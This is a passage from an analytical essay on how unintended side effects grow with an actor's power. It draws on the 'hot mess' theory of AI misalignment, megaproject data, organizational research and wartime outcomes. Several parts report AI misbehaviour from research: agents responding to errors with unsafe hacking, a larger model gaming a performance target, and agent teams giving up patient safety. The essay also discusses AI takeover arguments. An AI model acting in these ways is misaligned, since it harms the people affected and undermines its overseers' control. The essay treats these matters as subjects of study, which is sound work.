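Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then a researcher at Google Brain, proposed a related multiplication in his 2023 essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. He was answering the fear that a machine far more intelligent than people would pursue a slightly wrong goal so single-mindedly that it would destroy them. He doubts the single-mindedness. In his view, which a small survey of his colleagues' judgments supported, smarter entities tend to be less coherent, meaning that their behaviour is harder to explain as the pursuit of one consistent set of goals. But he concedes that they could still be more effective:

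effective capability ≈ total capability × coherent fraction

For example, an agent with a capability of 10 that applies 80 per cent of it coherently has an effective capability of 8. If its capability grows to 100 while the coherent fraction falls to 40 per cent, its effective capability rises to 40. The capability it applies incoherently also grows, from 2 to 60. Some of that will cancel out, as when one department undoes another's work, but the rest has effects that serve no goal. Sohl-Dickstein expects the resulting failures to resemble industrial accidents.

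One reader replied that the classic arguments about AI risk still hold if "intelligence" is replaced with what they called the "general competence factor", meaning intelligence times coherence. The reader added that developers select for this factor, because a brilliant but incoherent system would struggle in the marketplace, and perhaps even in training, against one that could finish a task.

The substitution restores the usual case for concern as long as the product keeps rising, and whether it does has to be measured. But the competence factor is a poor measure for counting side effects, because it doesn't show how much of an agent's capability is incoherent. An agent with a capability of 50 and a coherent fraction of 80 per cent has a factor of 40, and so does an agent with a capability of 100 and a coherent fraction of 40 per cent. The weaker agent has 10 units of capability pulling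 in no particular direction, and the stronger one has 60.

The pseudonymous writer gwern criticised the essay on different grounds, in a comment that *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* later called "a sufficient refutation". Gwern argued that getting from "smarter agents are less coherent" to "we should worry less" requires assuming that an agent can harm another only if it is the more coherent one. People and amoebas are a counterexample. An amoeba has few possible behaviours, and nearly all of them serve its survival. People are far less consistent, yet they kill amoebas whenever they pour bleach down a drain, usually without thinking about them. People are so much more powerful than amoebas that their lower coherence hardly matters.

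This is a good argument about reach, and Sohl-Dickstein could accept most of it, since he never claimed that incoherent machines were safe. But it makes the phrase "industrial accidents" less comforting, because an accident can be as deadly to those it affects as bleach is to an amoeba. Lauro Langosco similarly suggested, in a comment that *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment* quotes with approval, asking how much influence a system exerts on its environment instead of how coherent it is. The same notes give the example of a United States Congress with the power to achieve almost anything it wanted. Sohl-Dickstein's raters put Congress among the least coherent organizations, but few people would find that reassuring if it had such power.

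gwern also asked whether any measure of power already includes the cost of being inconsistent. If it does, anyone who discounts it again for incoherence is counting the same weakness twice. The answer depends on the measure. Optimization power and success rates do include the cost, because an agent that undermines itself hits fewer targets. Empowerment doesn't, because it measures what an agent's choices could determine if it made them well. Sohl-Dickstein's "total capability" would have to be something like empowerment, whereas the scores that people usually cite for AI systems are success rates. A forecaster who starts from those scores has no reason to subtract anything more for incoherence unless the new tasks demand more consistency than the tests did.

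Part of the disagreement is about what "coherence" means. A commenter on the *Hot Mess* critique distinguishes "relative coherence", which is how well an agent's parts work together compared with how well they could after small rearrangements, from "absolute coherence", which is the ability to put many things together at all. Google probably has less relative coherence than when it had fewer than ten employees, but it is vastly more capable and can carry out projects that the smaller company could not have attempted.

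### Merton's five causes

Whether the unintended share of effects falls fast enough depends partly on why actions have unintended effects. Merton's 1936 essay gives five causes, and greater capability clearly helps with only two of them.

*Ignorance* is an obvious cause of unintended effects. A better-informed actor can predict more of what will follow. But Merton pointed out that acquiring knowledge takes time and effort, so even a sensible actor has to act before it knows everything. A growing actor also has more to find out. A mining company that opens its first site abroad knows less about the rivers there than about the ones at home, so it may understand a smaller share of its activity even though its total knowledge has grown.

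Skill reduces *error*, which includes misjudging a situation, choosing poor means and carrying out a plan badly. Merton was particularly interested in habit, the assumption that what worked before will keep working. Success can make this error more likely because it gives an actor more reason to trust its methods. A large actor also helps change the conditions in which those methods worked. For example, a fishing fleet that has always prospered by fishing the same waters harder can keep doing so until no fish are left.

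Merton's third cause is *immediate interest*. An actor may want a result so badly that it doesn't consider the other consequences. Better foresight does little to help an actor that doesn't use it, and greater capability can make the problem worse by putting the result within reach.

*Basic values* have a similar effect when people do what their values require regardless of the consequences. Merton's example, taken from Max Weber, is the Protestant ethic. Believers worked hard and lived plainly as a religious duty, and the wealth they accumulated as a result eroded their plain living. If they had been more productive, this would presumably have happened sooner.

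Finally, some *predictions defeat themselves* because people respond to them. Marx predicted that workers would grow steadily poorer, and in Merton's account the prediction encouraged workers to organize, which slowed the process it described. This cause of unintended effects probably gets stronger as predictions reach more people. If one driver in a hundred follows a traffic app's warning about a bridge, the bridge still jams as predicted, but if most drivers follow it, the bridge is clear and the side road jams. The app's designers can fix this by sending drivers along different routes, but then they have to predict the drivers' reactions as well as the traffic.

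### What pushes the total up

More capable actors get harder tasks. *The Hot Mess of AI* notes, for example, that people entrust AI with more general and consequential tasks as it improves. This can raise the share of an actor's effects that are unintended, even while the actor gets better at every task. Suppose a junior surgeon does only routine operations and has complications in 5 per cent of them. A senior surgeon has complications in 1 per cent of routine operations and 12 per cent of difficult ones, but four fifths of her cases are difficult, so her overall rate is 9.8 per cent even though she is a much better surgeon. An evaluator who wants to know how well the senior surgeon steers should compare the two on the same operations. But a health ministry that wants to know how many complications to expect should use her overall rate, because it includes the operations that nobody would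 have attempted without her.

An agent's speed matters because correcting its mistakes takes time. If a supervisor needs an hour to notice a mistake, an agent that takes ten actions an hour will have built ten actions on top of it by then, and one that takes a thousand will have built a thousand. Feedback quick enough for the slower agent reaches the faster one after most of the damage is done.

Scale adds a further problem when one design does the work of many people. *How are AI agents used?* points out that AI agents often act faster than the people they replace, and that their actions are more correlated because they have had similar training. Suppose a hundred loan officers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of misreading a new rule. On average one will misread it, and the chance that more than ten will is close to zero. If a bank replaces them with a hundred copies of one program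 that has the same 1 per cent chance, the average is still one, but there is now a 1 per cent chance that all hundred misread the rule at once. A bank with enough capital to absorb one loan officer's mistakes may not have enough to absorb the same mistakes from a hundred copies. *How are AI agents used?* describes such structural risks as mostly theoretical so far.

A skilled actor can also keep going where a weaker one would have stopped. An agent that can't get around an error message, for example, has to stop and ask for help, which may be what its principal would have wanted. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) studied how AI agents respond to harmless errors in their environment. More recent and more capable OpenAI models appeared more likely to respond with unsafe behaviour that requires coding and hacking ability, although the evidence for this trend is limited.

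Other people also adapt to powerful actors. *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* (Friederich, 2025) gives the example of a state that cuts its nuclear arsenal to make war less likely. The cut also weakens the state's ability to retaliate, which can make a first strike more attractive to a rival. Few people change their plans in response to a small actor, so it can often treat its surroundings as fixed. An actor that grows powerful can no longer do this, and what it learned while it was small may mislead it.

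### What brings it down

Foreseeing side effects reduces them only if the actor wants to avoid them. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared smaller and larger AI models under pressure to meet a performance target. In one model family, the larger model behaved worse because it was better at gaming the target. In another, the larger model was better at predicting the consequences of an unsafe shortcut, refused to take it, and reported that it had missed the target. In both families, greater capability strengthened whatever consideration already dominated the model's plan.

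Testing reduces the total number of unintended effects by letting an actor make its mistakes on a small scale. If a company tries a new pesticide on one farm in a hundred before selling it everywhere, it can discover problems it failed to predict while only those farms are exposed. But a trial can miss harms that appear only with widespread use, such as resistance spreading among insects, and harms that take longer to appear than the trial lasts.

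The ability to undo mistakes can matter as much as the ability to avoid them. Suppose the mining company had grown to a reach of 100 and its unintended share had stayed at 20 per cent, but it had learned to reverse nine tenths of its unintended effects. The remaining unintended effects would total 2, the same as before it grew. Powerful actors often have an advantage in reversing mistakes because they can afford backups and clean-up crews. But they can also do things that no one can reverse, such as driving a species to extinction.

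Spare resources help in a similar way. They are the buffering term in the law of requisite variety. A hospital with its own generators doesn't need to predict a power cut. Spare money and time also weaken the influence of Merton's immediate interest, because an actor that can survive a delay has less reason to accept the first result available. These benefits depend on keeping the resources in reserve, so an actor that uses every gain for further expansion extends its reach without becoming better protected.

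The last mechanism requires no actor to learn anything. In a hypothetical group of a thousand firms, half are careless and have a 20 per cent chance each year of making a mistake that puts them out of business. The other half are careful and have a 2 per cent chance. After ten years, about 54 careless firms and 409 careful ones remain. The average yearly risk among the survivors has fallen from 11 per cent to about 4 per cent, although no firm has become more careful. If the survivors have also grown, an observer will find that large, old firms make fewer fatal mistakes and may wrongly conclude that growth made them careful.

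Elimination works only on mistakes that hurt the actor that makes them. A factory that poisons a river can stay profitable for decades if the harm falls on people downstream, so selection among factories doesn't reduce the pollution. Elimination also requires many actors and failures small enough for the others to survive, because otherwise a failure leaves no actors to select from.

### Distant effects

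All these calculations assume a cutoff date for counting effects. Without one, close to 100 per cent of almost every actor's effects would count as unintended.

The philosopher James Lenman argued for this in 2000. Shiller's *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* quotes his example of a bandit named Richard, who raids a village in what is now southern Germany a hundred years before the birth of Jesus. On a whim, Richard spares a pregnant woman named Angie, who turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) summarize his argument. Acts that affect who will be born typically have enormous consequences that nobody can trace. Many important acts are of this kind, and a very large number of trivial acts help bring them about. The foreseeable consequences are therefore "a drop in the ocean". Lenman used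 this argument against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences, but its claims about causes don't depend on any view of ethics.

Greaves shows in *Cluelessness* that even a small act can have many unintended effects. Suppose she helps an old lady across the road on her way home. Both of them are then a few seconds earlier or later everywhere they go that day, and so are the people they delay. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a difference of seconds almost certainly changes which child they conceive. Everything that child and its descendants do is then an effect of helping the old lady.

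Including later effects makes the unintended share useless as it stands. Suppose the chemical plant's operator causes 100 units of effects in the first year, 5 of them unintended, while the visitor with the hammer causes 100 units, 95 of them unintended. Now add to each 10,000 units of later effects that neither of them steered. Both unintended shares rise above 99 per cent, so the measure barely distinguishes the operator from the visitor.

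Greaves argues that distant effects neither fade nor cancel out. They don't fade because effects on who exists spread with each generation, and they don't cancel because their sum behaves like a random walk. If *n* independent effects are each equally likely to be good or bad by one unit, the expected size of the net result is about 0.8√*n*. That is 8 units for 100 effects and 80 units for 10,000, so the net result becomes ten times larger even though it falls from 8 per cent of the number of effects to 0.8 per cent. gwern makes the same point about an insurer that takes on more contracts, whose losses become steadier as a percentage while the worst possible loss gets bigger.

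Greaves's own answer is to look at expected effects instead of actual ones. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which leaving her at the kerb does. Someone deciding what to do should give the two stories equal weight, so they cancel out. Greaves calls this "simple" cluelessness. The reasoning relies on the principle that possibilities should be given equal probability when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman objects that the answer can then depend on how one divides up the possibilities. A book of unknown colour has a one-in-two chance of being red if the options are "red" and "not red", and a much smaller chance if every colour is a separate option. Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted version of the principle. People rely on narrower versions whenever they bet on a coin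 or learn from a medical trial.

Shiller thinks the effects themselves may dissipate if the world contains enough genuine chance. Putting the three of diamonds on top of a deck doesn't affect which card comes up after a fair shuffle. Similarly, sparing Angie may have made it possible for Hitler in particular to be born without changing the probability that someone like him would come to power. Shiller measures an act's influence with the same formula for change as in the eight-state world, and the result depends on which outcomes are listed. A trivial act may make a great difference to exactly who will exist but almost none to broad political outcomes, such as whether democracy flourishes in Australia in the next century. The argument works only if truly random events are common, and Shiller grants that nobody knows whether there are any.

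Neither answer covers what Greaves calls "complex" cluelessness. Handing out bednets against malaria saves children's lives, which has systematic effects on the size of the population. There are serious arguments both that these effects are good and that they are bad, and no obvious way to weigh them. The arguments on the two sides aren't symmetric, so the effects don't cancel in expectation. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

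Friederich divides distant effects in a more practical way. A causal link is "sensitive" if small changes in the circumstances would break it, and "insensitive" if it holds across many circumstances. A light switch turns on the lamp whatever the weather. Helping an old lady leads to the birth of a particular child only if countless other things happen exactly as they did, so it is arbitrary to credit the child to the person who helped her. An evaluator can leave sensitive effects out of both reach and the unintended share. This removes most of the distant effects Lenman describes and restores the difference between the operator and the visitor.

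Insensitive side effects count as unintended effects, and people can often study them. Because the charity handing out bednets had a record to examine, the charity evaluator GiveWell could check whether the program might breed insecticide-resistant mosquitoes, distort local markets for nets, cause unequal treatment within communities or draw skilled workers away from more urgent work. It concluded that none of these effects was likely to outweigh the benefits.

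Growing power makes it harder to steer outcomes toward intended goals. Friederich doubts that a medieval peasant could have systematically improved the prospects of people living several hundred years later. Almost all of the peasant's distant effects were sensitive to small changes in conditions, so an evaluator can ignore them. A government that can cool the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere has distant effects that would hold under a wide range of conditions, and some of them oppose each other. The particles would lower temperatures but also change rainfall. Once politicians regard the technique as a real option, they may do less to cut emissions, so the world could end up warmer than if nobody had started the research. There is no earlier attempt to learn from, and Friederich suspects that even a small trial might weaken the will to cut emissions.

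## The track record of large organizations

Firms and government agencies often write down their aims in advance, which makes it easier to judge how well they achieve what they intended. There are good reasons to expect an organization to get worse at this as it grows. Orders change as they pass down a hierarchy, and information gets lost on the way up. Plans need more people's consent, and members may assume that someone else is watching for trouble.

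In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson modelled hierarchies by assuming that each level carries out only a fraction of what the level above it intends. Suppose that fraction is 90 per cent and every manager supervises eight people. With four levels below the head of the firm, there are 8⁴ = 4,096 workers at the bottom, and 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, of their work serves the head's intention. A fifth level raises the number of workers to 32,768 and lowers the share to about 59 per cent. If everyone's work matters equally, the firm's total effect grows eightfold, but the unintended part grows about 9.5-fold because its share rises from 34 to 41 per cent.

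The share of the head's intention that is lost rises slowly because one extra level is enough to manage eight times as many workers. It could even fall if the larger firm can afford better managers. If each level kept 95 per cent of the intention, the five-level firm would keep 77 per cent overall, more than the smaller firm did. But good managers can still pursue the wrong goal. A bank that wants loyal customers can't easily measure loyalty, so it may tell its branches to open accounts instead, and a branch can meet that target by opening accounts that nobody uses.

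### Seventy agreements in Oakland

In the 1960s the Economic Development Administration, a US federal agency, tried to create jobs for unemployed people in Oakland, California, by paying for public works. Years later the programme had produced few of the planned jobs. The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky studied it in their 1973 book *Implementation* and, as *The EDA in Oakland* recounts, concluded that the causes of failure "were of a prosaic and everyday character". Many participants had to approve the work and then keep to what they had agreed.

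Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 agreements that the programme needed. If each one independently goes through with probability *p*, all of them go through with probability *p*⁷⁰. That is about 49 per cent when *p* is 99 per cent, but only about 3 per cent when *p* is 95 per cent, so a programme that nearly everyone supports can still be almost certain to fail.

In 1982 Elinor Bowen replied that this calculation treats every refusal as final, whereas officials ask again. If each try independently has a 95 per cent chance of success, two tries raise the chance of getting each agreement to 1 − 0.05² = 99.75 per cent, and the chance of getting all 70 to about 84 per cent. Officials can also bundle several approvals into one decision. The table shows the chance of getting every agreement, and its last column assumes that officials combine the 70 agreements into 10.

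| Chance of agreement per try | 70 agreements, one try each | 70 agreements, two tries each | 10 bundles, one try each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.06% | 49% | 35% |
| 95% | 3% | 84% | 60% |
| 99% | 49% | 99% | 90% |

Bowen also pointed out that agreements affect one another. If the first ten each have a 95 per cent chance, and their success raises the chance of each of the other sixty to 99.9 per cent, the programme has a 56 per cent chance of succeeding. Officials can also drop the parts of a policy that need the most approvals, although they then get less of what they wanted.

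Retrying works when the problem is lost paperwork or bad timing, but much less well when people are firmly opposed. If 2 of the 5 percentage points of failure at each step come from people who will never agree, the chance of succeeding at all 70 steps is only 0.98⁷⁰, or about 24 per cent, even with unlimited retries.

The calculation also concerns a particular kind of failure, in which an agreement falls through. Less usually gets done as a result, so the organization loses power over outcomes as well as the power to steer them. A reckless plan needs approval from the same seventy people, so an organization that cuts its approvals to ten will carry out more of its bad plans as well as more of its good ones.

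### What happens to budgets, deadlines and benefits

The economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues have built a database of major projects that is the largest body of evidence on how organizations carry out their plans. In *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026) compare costs for 11,011 projects of 23 types in 126 countries. They define cost overrun as the actual cost divided by the estimate at the final investment decision, adjusted for inflation. About half the projects went over budget. The true record may be worse, because the sample includes only projects with good written records, and organizations that keep them are probably better managed than most.

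Very few big projects meet their targets for budget, schedule and benefits. Flyvbjerg and Gardner's *How Big Things Get Done* reports that nearly 48 per cent finish on budget, 8.5 per cent finish on budget and on time, and 0.5 per cent do both and deliver the expected benefits. The database behind these figures has since grown to more than 22,000 projects, and the Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026) gives almost the same results, at 50, 8 and 0.5 per cent.

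These figures measure how well projects match their forecasts, and a forecast is an imperfect guide to what anyone intended. A sponsor who quotes a low price to get a railway approved has steered the outcome well if the railway is built, even though the database records an overrun. The same overrun is an unintended effect for the treasury that has to pay for it.

The evidence on benefits is weaker than the evidence on costs. Välilä (2024), in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*, notes that the database, which is not freely accessible, measures benefits by first-year demand, such as passenger numbers, and leaves out running costs and wider benefits. In *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015), only 327 projects had data on both costs and benefits. On average, they cost 1.53 times the forecast and delivered 0.89 times the forecast benefits.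 A project with those errors would achieve 0.89 ÷ 1.53 = 58 per cent of its promised ratio of benefits to costs. If planners had promised two dollars of benefit per dollar spent, it would deliver about 1.16 and still be worth building. If they had promised 1.50, it would deliver 0.87, and its costs would exceed its benefits. Välilä's simulations also suggest that the forecast errors, though large, don't prove that the projects did more harm than good.

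Unexpected benefits sometimes make up for a project's unexpected costs, but on average they didn't in the 327 projects, whose benefits fell short as well. The economist Albert Hirschman had thought they would, because planners underestimate both the difficulties ahead and their own ability to find creative solutions. The Sydney Opera House fits his view, since it went 1,400 per cent over budget and became one of the best-known buildings in the world. The Project Management Institute describes both the Opera House and an opposite case, in which a German supermarket company introduced an award-winning accounting system on schedule for half a billion euros. Fifteen months later a new chief executive scrapped it because it didn't suit the business.

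Greater technical ability has not made megaproject forecasts more reliable. According to *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), overruns stayed high and constant over the 70 years for which comparable data exist, although engineers' tools improved enormously. Builders may have used their new abilities to attempt harder projects, or planners may have remained as optimistic as before. Either way, this is evidence that control does not improve automatically with capability.

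### Why solar farms stay on budget

Some kinds of project are far more predictable than others, as these figures from Flyvbjerg and colleagues show.

| Project type | Projects | Average overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Information technology | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
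| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the difference to modularity. A solar farm consists of thousands of nearly identical panels, so a crew gets many tries. If it mounts the first panel badly, it loses only that panel and does better on the next. Builders of a one-off project may not discover a mistake until they have built on top of it. Workers on the Sydney Opera House had to dynamite much of what they had already built and start again.

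Repetition also makes each unit cheaper. The price of solar panels falls by about 20 per cent every time cumulative production doubles, whereas nuclear plants, which are usually designed for their site, have generally become more expensive as companies have built more. *How to Solve Big Problems* (2022) makes a similar argument about space, contrasting NASA's one-off projects with SpaceX's repeatable platform. Comparing two organizations can't establish the general point, though, especially when they had different goals.

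Modularity seems to matter most for the worst cases. Flyvbjerg and colleagues classed solar power, wind power, electricity transmission and pipelines as modular, and found an average overrun of 12 per cent, against 54 per cent for everything else. For the projects that went over budget, they fitted a Pareto distribution, in which the share of projects above a cost ratio *x* is proportional to *x*^(−α). Doubling *x* cuts that share to about a sixth for modular projects (α = 2.63), but only to about half for the others (α = 0.97). A Pareto distribution with α below 1 has no finite average, so if the fit holds for extreme cases, a planner can't find a safe reserve by averaging past overruns.

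However, the test is partly circular. The four project types classed as modular were also the four with the smallest average overruns, and the researchers had no independent measure of modularity. The explanation is plausible, but a fairer test would have someone classify the projects without seeing their costs.

A project's size also seems to affect how well it goes. *Big is Fragile* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2017) accepts that large investments bring economies of scale but argues that their exposure to uncertainty grows disproportionately. Even so, a company can make a solar farm ten times larger by adding panels, without making the work ten times harder to control. Some huge one-off projects also go well. Thousands of people from many organizations built Terminal 5 at London's Heathrow on budget and on time. Flyvbjerg and Gardner credit contracts that gave companies no incentive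 to blame each other, and managers who made it safe for workers to report problems.

### Larger firms are better managed

Larger firms scored higher for management on average in a 2007 study of 732 manufacturing firms by the economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen, and in later surveys. This suggests that size doesn't inevitably weaken control. For the 2007 study, interviewers telephoned managers and scored 18 practices from 1 to 5, including how the firm tracked its production, set targets and dealt with poor performance. The managers didn't know they were being scored, and the interviewers didn't know how well the firm was doing financially.

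Part of the explanation is probably that well-managed firms grow. Bloom and other economists tested the effect of management by giving free consulting to randomly chosen Indian textile plants. Productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year, partly because the plants caught more defects, and within three years the firms that received help had opened more plants. These firms therefore got better at steering before they extended their reach. This differs from the earlier example of selection among careless and careful firms, because the plants themselves improved.

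The scores mostly measure how well a firm pursues its own aims. A factory could get top marks for tracking its output even if its managers don't know what it releases into a river. The scores do show that feedback and clear targets can more than offset the difficulties of size, at least inside the firm.

Comparing a large organization with a small one also leaves out tasks that only the large one can attempt. Nobody can build an airport terminal alone. In Barry's terms, a lone builder's effort doesn't raise the chance of getting a terminal, while an organization's effort may raise it from zero to near certainty. An organization that finishes the terminal a year late has steered the outcome imperfectly but has still produced it.

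### When nobody checks the whole

People in groups may fail to act because each expects someone else to. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, 85 per cent of people who thought they alone could hear a stranger having a seizure went for help, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others could hear it too. But if five people each have an independent 31 per cent chance of acting, the chance that at least one does is 84 per cent, so the victim would be about as likely to get help as with a single bystander.

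Teams of AI agents can do worse than single agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Anthropic model. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose which goal to sacrifice, and the teams gave up more safety than the single agents did.

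Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, had the largest gap. Its single agents' programs caught about 59 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than its teams' programs did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 and 5 points for the two weaker models. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A model's capability therefore did not predict how safely a team of its copies would behave, and neither did its behaviour when working alone.

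To find the cause, the researchers had another AI model read the transcripts and note whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often, even though any of nine agents could have done them. Each coder tended to stick to its own module, which is usually sensible but left no agent responsible for the whole program. Once the statistical analysis accounted for the three behaviours, the average gap on the sepsis task shrank from 24 points to 4. This is good evidence for diffused responsibility, though the model reading the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgments. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news task.

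Peer review among the agents did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with the two most capable models. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work and to make one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change any file. Making one coder responsible restored testing and repair, while the specification seemed mainly to make the coders more cautious. In a separate consulting-proposal task, an independent ethics lead raised one model's teams above the single-agent level.

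Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, on tasks designed to make safety and business goals conflict, so the size of the gaps may not carry over to ordinary work. But every agent had been trained to behave well on its own, and none had a hostile goal, so the result is a reason not to judge a team by its individual members.

### What corporations reveal about the case for AI risk

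In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, published by AI Impacts, Katja Grace questions the usual argument that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The argument is that capable AI systems will probably pursue goals, that those goals will probably differ from human ones, and that systems with such goals and superhuman abilities will take control of the future. Grace applies the same reasoning to corporations, which pursue goals such as revenue rather than human welfare and can do things far beyond any individual's abilities. Yet people generally regard the problems corporations cause as manageable. Grace says that anyone who accepts the argument for AI but not for corporations needs to explain the difference.

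One possible reason the original argument does not apply to corporations is that they consist of people, who can refuse orders, resign or report wrongdoing. Another is that corporations are not intelligent or coherent enough. Grace anticipates both answers and replies that the argument should then include these conditions. That is fair, and the question then becomes whether future AI systems will have the same limitations.

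Critics of the comparison between corporations and AI systems argue that the limits on corporate power won't hold for AI. A corporation employs a small fraction of humanity and has to spend much of its effort getting its own members to cooperate, so it has no obvious way to become more powerful than everyone else combined. AI developers, by contrast, can keep making their systems more capable and may be able to run many copies that share the same aims. Others reply that rival AI systems could keep one another in check, as firms do, and that copies may also find it hard to coordinate, especially in secret.

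*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* objects instead to the use of corporations as the example. The most powerful human organizations are governments, which have built nuclear arsenals, come close to using them several times, and caused some of history's worst disasters. Corporations may have behaved better partly because governments would never let them own such weapons. Including governments makes the record much less reassuring, though no government has ever controlled everyone or lasted forever.

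Grace's comparison is strongest against the claim that any powerful actor with imperfect goals must lead to catastrophe. Corporations show that people can live with such actors, and often benefit from them, as long as outsiders can restrain them and they depend on human cooperation. The comparison is much less reassuring about AI systems that could replace their workers, suppliers and inspectors with copies of themselves. Such a system might avoid the seventy agreements that slow a human organization down, but the sepsis experiment suggests that it could still have nobody responsible for the safety of the whole.

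## The track record of states

Unlike firms, states can tax, conscript and bomb, yet they often fail to get what they want even from much weaker opponents. Baldwin's 1979 article *Power Analysis and World Politics* named this the "paradox of unrealized power." The United States had recently failed to get its way in Vietnam, and an oil embargo by Arab states with far smaller armies had affected US foreign policy.

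The usual explanation is that the state had the resources to succeed, but its leaders lacked the skill or will to use them well. Baldwin prefers the explanation that its resources were wrong for the task, as if it had "a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". Nuclear weapons help a state deter a nuclear attack, but they don't win over villagers in a distant country, and a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened voters with them would certainly lose. Money is far more flexible. The owner of an oilfield can sell it and buy a factory, but no state can trade its ability to deter an attack for the leadership of the Third World.

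The two explanations make different predictions. If a state uses its resources badly, better leaders should improve its results at all kinds of tasks. If it has the wrong resources, it should do well at some tasks and badly at others, and more of the same resources won't help much with the tasks it does badly.

The paradox also depends on how analysts measure power. Jeffrey Hart's *Three approaches to the measurement of power in international relations* (1976) distinguishes control over resources, control over other actors, and control over events and outcomes. A state may have plenty of resources without controlling other actors. When Britain put economic pressure on Iceland in 1953, for example, Iceland moved its trade to the Soviet Union. Many outcomes also depend on several actors at once. In the 1970s, an oil exporter that raised its price alone would have lost its customers, but the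 exporters could raise prices together. Hart preferred to measure control over outcomes because it allows for such joint action. This measure is also the closest of the three to steering, as long as the analyst counts only outcomes that the state wanted.

### Why strong states lose wars

Wars are a good test of the paradox because historians have listed them and can usually say who won. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, measured each side's strength by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He halved the stronger side's score, since great powers have commitments elsewhere, and called a war asymmetric if that score was still at least five times the weaker side's. In 1965 the United States had 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, and North Vietnam had 19 million and 256,000. Even after halving, the American score was about 50 times North Vietnam's.

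Because the score is a product, a country can pass the threshold with only 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its opponent. Still, the stronger side should win nearly all such wars if resources decide them. In a later book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft found that the stronger side won 71.5 per cent of 200 wars between 1800 and 2003, and that its share of victories fell steadily over that period.

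| Period | Asymmetric wars | Won by the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% |

Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that strong states lose small wars because they have less at stake. Their survival doesn't depend on the result, so a frustrated public or a rival elite eventually forces them to withdraw. Arreguín-Toft replies that strong states often behave as if much is at stake, as Britain did in South Africa when it believed its route to India was in danger. Mack's theory also doesn't explain why strong states have lost more often over time, since the same threshold for counting a state as stronger applies in every period. Other writers point to the spread of modern small arms, the rise of nationalism, or the decline of authoritarian great powers that could ignore casualties and the laws of war.

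Arreguín-Toft argues that the outcome depends on how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy attacks the enemy's armed forces. An indirect strategy attacks its will to fight. Weaker sides do this through guerrilla warfare, and stronger sides through what he calls "barbarism", the systematic violation of the laws of war. When both sides used the same approach, the stronger one won 76 per cent of the time. When their approaches differed, the weaker one won 63 per cent of the time, and the wars lasted 4.9 years on average instead of 2.7.

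In Vietnam, American forces won most of the big battles against regular units, so North Vietnam moved more of its resources into guerrilla war, where American artillery and air strikes killed many civilians. The United States also bombed the North to break its willingness to support the guerrillas, but reports by Defense Secretary Robert McNamara indicated that destroying the targets there had no military value. Baldwin's bridge hand analogy explains why a state would win pitched battles and lose a guerrilla war better than a general lack of skill does.

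However, strategy explains only a small part of the trend. The share of wars in which the two sides' approaches differed rose from 5.9 per cent in the first period to 22.2 per cent in the last. If the stronger side had kept winning 76 per cent of wars with matching approaches and 37 per cent of the others, this change would have lowered its overall rate of victory by about 6 percentage points, but the rate fell by 39. Some of the remaining fall may be due to nationalism, and some to harder aims, such as creating a stable, friendly government in another country rather than only defeating its army.

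The results also depend on how one defines winning. The 2001 article counts stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side, although a state that only wanted to contain a rebellion might be content with a stalemate. The end date matters too. The book's totals imply that it counted the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq that began in the early 2000s as victories for the stronger side, but the Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021.

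### Giving orders and carrying them out

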